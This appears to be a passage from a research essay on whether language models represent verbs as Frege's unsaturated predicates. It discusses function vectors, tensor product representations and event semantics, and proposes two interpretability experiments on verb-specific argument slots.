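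Adding this vector to a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the largest Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J continued with the opposite 67.7% of the time with the vector and 0.3% of the time without it.

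In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang (2024) reports a similar result for facts. Some vectors at the last token of a prompt express only the relation, and they still express it when moved to a prompt about something else.

Function vectors separate an operation from its argument more clearly than the relational formulas do, because the same vector works with many new words. But Todd and colleagues say that a function vector only triggers a procedure. Adding it in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after the usual insertion point carry out the procedure. The vector is like a function's name in a computer program, and the model's weights contain the code it calls.

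Function vectors can be added and subtracted. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last word of a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first word. The result should make the model give the capital of the last country. With this vector, GPT-J was correct 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the task. But the same method for translating the last word into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

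Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt, which would limit the tasks it can perform. In the simplified transformer they analyzed, an example with input *x* and output *y* contributes the matrix *y x*ᵀ. Suppose the task is to swap the lawyer, (1, 0), and the author, (0, 1). Two separate examples, one for each direction, add up to the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which performs the swap. If we blend the two examples equally, the input and the output are both (1, 1), so the matrix contains only ones and returns (1, 1) for both people. No other blend can perform the swap either, because the matrix from a single example can return only multiples of one vector.

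Dong and colleagues confirmed that task vectors fail in practical language models on certain one-to-one tasks where the theory predicts failure. They also got better results by inserting several vectors into prompts with examples. But the limit can't apply to every one-to-one task, since Todd and colleagues' vector for capitals was right 83% of the time in GPT-J. A vector can probably activate a mapping the model has already learned even if it couldn't specify that mapping by itself.

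### Stored facts and sentences just read

GPT-J learned in training that Miles Davis played the trumpet, but it can learn that the lawyer saved the author only from the prompt. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contradicted what it had learned in training. Each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then left the model to complete the statement a third time. The model almost always repeated the falsehood. But when they applied the relation's formula to the vector at the last "England", the true answer came first 54% of the time and was among the top three 71% of the time. The formula thus often recovered what the model had learned in training instead of the information in the prompt. A formula for who saved whom would have to recover the information in the prompt.

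Most of these operations also take a single argument. "Capital of" takes a country, and "opposite of" takes a word. Even when a relation connects two things, as "plays" does with Miles Davis and the trumpet, the model is given one and supplies the other as the answer. The sentence "The lawyer saved the author" gives both arguments, and the model has to keep them in different slots of the same predicate.

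The TPR fits described earlier offer some indirect evidence on whether each verb is a different operation on its arguments. If it were, the contribution of "chef" as object to the sentence's vector should change with the verb. In a fitted TPR, that contribution is the same whether the verb is "see" or "help". Zhang and McCoy's fits still closely matched the vectors of sentence-embedding models, which leaves little room for verb-specific operations in those vectors. The fits were worse for language models, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining variation depends on particular pairings of verbs and nouns. Researchers could measure this by fitting a separate matrix for each verb, as Baroni and Zamparelli did for adjectives, and testing whether it predicts the vectors better than the TPR for nouns left out of the fitting.

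## Can Frege's criterion be turned into a test?

Fitting a separate matrix for each verb could show that verbs act on their arguments in different ways, but Frege's idea of an unsaturated predicate involves more than that. It implies at least five conditions on a model's representation of "ξ saved ζ":

1. The same predicate recurs with different arguments.
2. Its places are distinct and ordered, so swapping the arguments can change the result.
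3. A place can be open, and filling one of two places leaves a predicate with one place.
4. Predicates and names are of different kinds and can't trade positions.
5. The whole results from applying the predicate to its arguments, with nothing else needed to join them.

Frege didn't draw up this list. A code can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. The table compares four codes. The last, designed by Coecke and colleagues, represents each verb as a tensor with a dimension for each argument.

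| Condition | Bag of concepts | Atomic pairs | TPR with a verb slot | One tensor per verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predicate recurs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its places are distinct | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filling one place leaves a one-place predicate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Predicates and names differ in kind | No | No | No | Yes |
| The whole results from application | No | No | No | Yes |

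Most evidence from language models concerns the first two rows, where a tensor product representation (TPR) does as well as a tensor for each verb.

### What would count as evidence

Recurrence is the easiest condition to meet. McCoy and colleagues used a single vector for each verb, and their formula worked even for nouns they had withheld from a slot. But the word "saved" itself recurs in such sentences, so an unordered bag of concepts would also meet the condition. A component that still works when the wording changes would be better evidence. Researchers could find the component for "saved" in active sentences, then replace it with the one for "thanked" in the model's representation of "The author was saved by the lawyer". The model should then answer that the lawyer thanked the author. It might not, since Denning and colleagues found that sentence vectors depend more on words and syntax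 than on who did what to whom.

For the places to be distinct, the model must mark the saver and the person saved differently regardless of word order. Dawlah and colleagues tested something close to this with actives and passives, clefts, relative clauses and datives (sentences about giving something to someone). Their probes identified the role almost perfectly, and word order can't explain this because the sentences varied role and position independently. But the result fits a general category of agents just as well as it fits a place specific to "saved".

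None of the experiments described so far tests directly for an open place. In Frege's formal language, places can be filled one at a time, as in Pickel's example, where "ξ = ζ" becomes "ξ = γ" and then "γ = γ". One of Zhang and McCoy's prompts, "the student will be seen by the", stops at a similar point, where we know who is seen but not who sees. However, a model that had learned only which words tend to follow "by the" would also predict a noun there, so that prediction alone is not enough to show that the model represents an open place.

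The difference in kind is harder to test. In a fitted TPR, "lawyer" and "saved" have vectors of the same length, and the formula could just as easily compute a code with "saved" as the subject and "lawyer" as the verb. A probe could no doubt tell nouns from verbs in a language model, but that would show only that the model distinguishes parts of speech, which isn't the distinction Frege made. "Nobody" is the subject of "Nobody saved the author", but it isn't a name. On Frege's mature view, it stands for a second-level function, which takes the predicate "ξ saved the author" as its argument. Heck and May explain that logicians before Frege treated names as predicates, and that Frege came to think this made it impossible to represent generality properly. "Socrates is mortal" and "All men are mortal" look alike, but their parts combine in very different ways.

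Sentences that combine words like "everyone" and "someone" could provide a test. "Everyone saved someone" can mean that everyone saved the same person or that each saved a possibly different person. "Everyone" is the subject and "someone" the object in both readings, so a representation that records only which word fills which slot can't distinguish them. Researchers could use a preceding sentence to settle the reading, then check whether the model's vectors for the two readings differ in a way that carries over to new verbs. If they do, the model represents more than which slot "everyone" fills. The preceding sentences would need matching words, because otherwise the vectors might differ only in the information they retain from those sentences.

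Finally, the predicate itself should do the combining. In an 1882 letter that Heck and May quote, Frege denied that a subject and its predicate need anything further to relate them, because the predicate's own content already does this. In a TPR, by contrast, the same multiplication and the same matrix *W* join every noun to its slot, whatever the verb. If changing only the verb's vector changed how the model combines the two nouns, that would be evidence that the verb does the combining. Function vectors show that a vector can trigger an operation in a language model, but most of those operations took a single word as their argument. The evidence would also have to rule out word association. A model may represent "chef" slightly differently after "boiled" because chefs often boil things, which would make the noun's contribution depend on the verb even if the verb isn't a function.

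### The verb as one more filler

Zhang and McCoy, like McCoy and colleagues, treat the verb as a filler in a slot called "verb" in their codes for simple sentences, and they give every verb the same subject and object slots. This is a sensible way to test whether models separate slots from fillers. But the success of these codes supports the claim that models bind fillers to slots, not that they represent predicates as unsaturated, because the slots belong to the sentence rather than to a verb such as "saved".

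The tests with withheld pairs don't change this. In their test on sentences, McCoy and colleagues withheld only nouns, and both clauses of each test sentence had the same verb, as in "The captain helped the baker, and the spy helped the poet". The test therefore couldn't show whether the slot for who helps differs from the slot for who saves.

The verbs in these experiments also had the same number of places. Zhang and McCoy's sentences all had a subject and an object, as did the main clauses in the language tasks for GPT-OSS. The formula therefore never had to represent that "slept" has one place and "gave" has three. If we add "author" as an object to the code for "The lawyer slept", the result is as well formed as any other code, even though for Frege the number of places is part of what makes a predicate what it is.

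Nothing in the code for "The lawyer saved" indicates that an object is missing. One could call it a one-place predicate because adding an object to it gives the code for a whole sentence, but the same is true of the code for "The lawyer slept". In both cases, the result comes from the general rule for adding pairs.

### Event semantics as a rival

The fitted codes are closer to another theory of verbs. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed in 1967 that sentences about actions say that an event of a certain kind took place. Later versions of the theory, called neo-Davidsonian, treat the participants separately. On such an account, "The lawyer saved the author" means that there is an event *e* such that

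*e* is a saving, the agent of *e* is the lawyer, and the patient of *e* is the author.

The verb has only one place, for the event, and the agent and patient relations are the same for all verbs. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses this format to interpret English sentences. Its Agent, Theme (roughly the patient) and Recipient relations each take an individual and an event and give a proposition.

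A TPR with a verb slot has a similar form, with one term for the kind of event and one for each participant. Taken alone, the existing fits therefore support event semantics more than Frege's account of verbs. The match isn't exact, because the fits used subjects and objects rather than agents and patients. A representation of several events would also need a counterpart to *e* to show which agent goes with which patient. The tags that link a person to a country in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments could serve this purpose.

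Paul Pietroski, a philosopher and linguist, doubts that verbs in human languages are Fregean predicates. In *Conjoining Meanings* (2018), he argues that words contribute mostly one-place predicates, which combine much as "brown" and "cow" do in "brown cow". One of his reasons is that the same verb can take different numbers of arguments. We can say that someone kicked, kicked a ball, or kicked someone a ball. If the number of places were part of the verb's meaning, we would seem to need several verbs "kick". Pietroski accepts that people may also have relational concepts with two or more places, but denies that verbs simply express them. If he is right, we shouldn't be surprised to find that a network trained on human text handles verbs without giving them ordered places.

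Event semantics still uses unsaturated predicates. "*e* is a saving" is incomplete until we supply an event, and the agent relation has two places. In the system of *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, even "there is" is a function that takes a predicate as its argument, as it was for Frege. Event semantics removes only the verb's places for the saver and the one saved.

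The two accounts can also coexist. *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) gives "John loves Mary" two codes. In the first, the verb takes "Mary" as its object and then "John" as its subject, which gives a single number. The second adds a term for John as agent to a term for Mary as theme. As written, this sum doesn't include the verb, so it would be the same for "John hates Mary". A language model could likewise use both kinds of code, in which case evidence for one wouldn't refute the other.

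### First proposal: do the slots belong to the verb?

This experiment and the next are proposals, not descriptions of completed work. The first compares slots that all verbs share with slots that belong to particular verbs. Let *v* be the model's vector at the final full stop. For each verb, researchers would subtract the vector for a reversed sentence from the vector for the original:

*D*(saved) = *v*(The lawyer saved the author) − *v*(The author saved the lawyer)

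*D*(thanked) = *v*(The lawyer thanked the author) − *v*(The author thanked the lawyer)

In a TPR with shared slots, the verb's contribution cancels within each line. The remainder depends only on the two nouns and the two slots, so *D*(saved) equals *D*(thanked). Any association between "lawyer" and "saved" that doesn't depend on their order cancels too. If each verb has its own slots, the two differences will usually be unequal.

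The small verb tensor from the previous section, where (1, 0) means true and (0, 1) means false, illustrates this. If the lawyer saved the author but not the other way round, *D*(saved) is (1, −1). If neither thanked the other, *D*(thanked) is (0, 0).

In a real model, the two differences will never be exactly equal. A network's nonlinear steps can make them differ slightly, and the model may also represent how likely each event is, for example that authors thank lawyers more often than lawyers thank authors. Researchers would therefore also have to test whether verb-specific slots help predict new combinations.

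With the 80 nouns and 16 verbs of McCoy and colleagues, there are 2,560 combinations of noun, verb and slot. Suppose the researchers withhold a tenth of them. "Captain" might never be the subject of "saved", although it is the subject of other verbs and the object of "saved". They could then compare three formulas:

| Formula | What it can use to predict the captain as saver |
|---|---|
| Slots shared by all verbs | The captain as subject of other verbs |
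| Separate slots for each verb | The captain in other slots, and other people as savers |
| One stored item per noun, verb and slot | Nothing |

The formula with separate slots will fit familiar sentences at least as well as the one with shared slots, because it can give all verbs the same slots. McCoy and colleagues make the same point about role schemes that contain simpler ones. So only the withheld combinations can distinguish the two formulas. If separate slots predict them better, each verb probably has its own slots. Otherwise, the result supports the shared slots of event semantics, or simply grammatical subjects and objects.

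Even with clear evidence for separate slots, the 32 role vectors, such as those for "saver" and "thanker", could be unrelated to the vectors for the verbs. Researchers could test for a connection by fitting a rule that computes a verb's slots from the verb's own vector, then trying it on verbs left out of the fitting. If the rule worked on those verbs, the result would be closer to Frege's view that the link between subject and predicate belongs to the predicate. The test would probably need hundreds of verbs, because a flexible rule can fit 16 by chance.

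*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) is a precedent for testing nouns and verbs separately. It tests new words in a task about singular and plural subjects, while keeping the sentence structure the same. One condition introduces 13 new subject nouns, including "lawyer" and "nurse", and another introduces 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run". For argument slots, the important condition would pair a familiar noun with a familiar verb in a combination that is new to the formula.

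### Second proposal: what does the model have after "The lawyer saved"?

The second experiment examines the part of a sentence that comes before its object, such as "The lawyer saved". In Frege's terms, this is the one-place predicate "the lawyer saved ζ", where ζ marks the gap for the object. In event semantics, it means that there was a saving and that the lawyer was its agent. This description is less specific than the full sentence, but it has no gap.

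A model that predicts the next word will obviously treat "The lawyer saved" and "The lawyer slept" differently, because an object is likely only after the first. A fairer comparison would be between these openings:

- The author was saved by the
- The author was saved near the

A noun comes next in both, possibly "lawyer", but the lawyer would fill a place of "saved" only in the first. If the model's vectors distinguish the two in the same way for many verbs, and the difference doesn't just reflect the word "by", then the expectation of a noun can't explain the difference.

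A model could represent an open place in several ways. In a TPR, it could leave out the object's term or use a blend of likely objects, since McCoy and colleagues note that a slot in a TPR can hold several fillers with different weights. The model could also have a special vector for "not yet filled". Such a vector would be useful to the model, but it would only mark the gap, as the letter ζ does, and would not make "the lawyer saved" a function.

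To test for a function, researchers could follow each opening with many different objects and fit a formula for the vector at the full stop:

*v* = *M* × object + *k*

They could fit *M* and *k* on 60 nouns and test them on 20 others, with noun vectors of perhaps 15 numbers so that the formula can't fit everything. In a TPR with shared slots, only *k* depends on the opening, while with verb tensors *M* does too. In the small example, *M* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) for "The lawyer saved" but rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) for "The author saved". They could then check whether a separate *M* for each opening gives better predictions for new objects than a shared one.

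This comparison describes the finished sentence. To find out what the model already has at the verb, researchers could copy the vector at "saved" from "The lawyer saved" to the position of "thanked" in "The judge thanked the author", and ask who did what to the author:

| Answer | What the copied vector probably supplied |
|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | "The lawyer saved ζ" |
| The judge saved the author | "ξ saved ζ", or just the word "saved" |
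| The judge thanked the author | Nothing that the model needed |

We should expect the second answer in the earliest layers, because the vector there contains little more than the word. It would be interesting if the answer changed to the lawyer in a later layer. By that point, the model would have combined the subject with the verb.

The copied vector might still contain only "lawyer" and "saved", and the model could infer that the lawyer is the saver because the author is the object. To rule this out, the opening could mention two people, as in "The judge said that the lawyer saved" or "The lawyer said that the judge saved". Both openings contain the same words, so a bag of concepts would lead to the same answer after either one. A one-place predicate should lead to "the lawyer" after the first and "the judge" after the second.

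An ordinary parser is a poor way to decide which sentence openings are incomplete. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) ran a parser on every opening of 500 sentences to show how early their structure becomes available. Because the parser had to choose a category for each opening, it treated 77% of them as complete sentences, which made the measure useless. The study instead counted predicates whose arguments had all appeared. In English main clauses, a relation's last argument tends to come late, so the relation tends to be counted late.

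### Would a positive result have anything to do with Frege?

Frege's senses are not psychological states, so no result about a network could confirm or refute what he said about thoughts. Heck and May stress that the question of how senses form a thought is about how sentences get their truth-conditions, not about the psychology of thinking. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the logicians who first developed formal theories of meaning didn't propose them as psychological models either. We can still take a structure from Frege's theory and test whether a network has it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, also uses Frege's and Russell's theories to interpret language models, but grants that other theories may be closer to how such models work.

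Heck and May's syntactic reading makes this borrowing easier, because it concerns how a system uses its signs. They quote Frege's remark of 1881 that a sign for a property never appears without at least an indication of something that might have the property. This condition makes more sense for the vectors that a language model computes once "saved" is part of a sentence than for its stored vector for "saved", which is like the word printed on a card. If the condition is taken strictly, every language model fails it, because the stored vector exists before the model processes any sentence.

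Another objection, which repeats the problem of the concept *horse*, is that neither a vector nor a matrix can be an unsaturated predicate. A vector for "saved" is a list of numbers, as complete as the list for "lawyer". A matrix has the same problem, because researchers can name, copy and average it like any other object.

A vector is an object, but the network could still use it as the sign for a function. The printed word "saved" is also an object, and Frege didn't think this made the predicate complete. Pickel points out that Frege referred to the sense of "not" with a phrase that has its own gap, "the negation of …". Researchers can similarly report what a vector does when the model combines it with the vector for a noun. Whether a vector is unsaturated would then depend on how later layers use it, so nobody could establish this by inspecting the vector alone. This reply gives up Frege's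 claim that a concept can't be named, but the loss seems small because Price found no good argument for that claim.

The proposed experiments don't require a sentence to have a unique analysis, or its code to contain a unique predicate. This matters because Frege allowed several analyses of one thought, and his formal rules guarantee this, according to Pickel. A verb tensor can take its subject or its object first, and a model with this structure should do well both with "The lawyer saved", followed by various objects, and with "The author was saved by", followed by various agents. Doing well with only one of these would suggest a preferred order. Heck and May think that different analyses may only group the same parts differently, which would make the parts a better target for the test. Either way, a test that accepts any analysis can't fail, so researchers should choose the analyses in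 advance.

The most serious worry is that almost any system can be described in terms of functions. For any set of sentence vectors, even random ones, there is a function that maps each noun to the vector for the sentence in which that noun saves the author. Such a function is only a table. To be informative, it must follow from a simple rule that researchers fit on some nouns and that also works for others. This kind of test can fail, as McCoy and colleagues' formula did for their network of unrelated random vectors. The formula also had trouble with a transformer they had trained normally, which reorders a list by taking letters from its two ends in turn, changing Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. This was the only one of their small networks for which the formula's average score on withheld pairs wasn't well above guessing.

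A rule that predicts new cases could still describe a regularity that the model doesn't use, so the experiments also need interventions like the copied verb. Before testing a language model, researchers should try both experiments on three networks they have built, one with shared slots, one with verb tensors, and one with a random item for every combination of noun, verb and slot. If the experiments find verb-specific places in the network with shared slots, the experiments are flawed.
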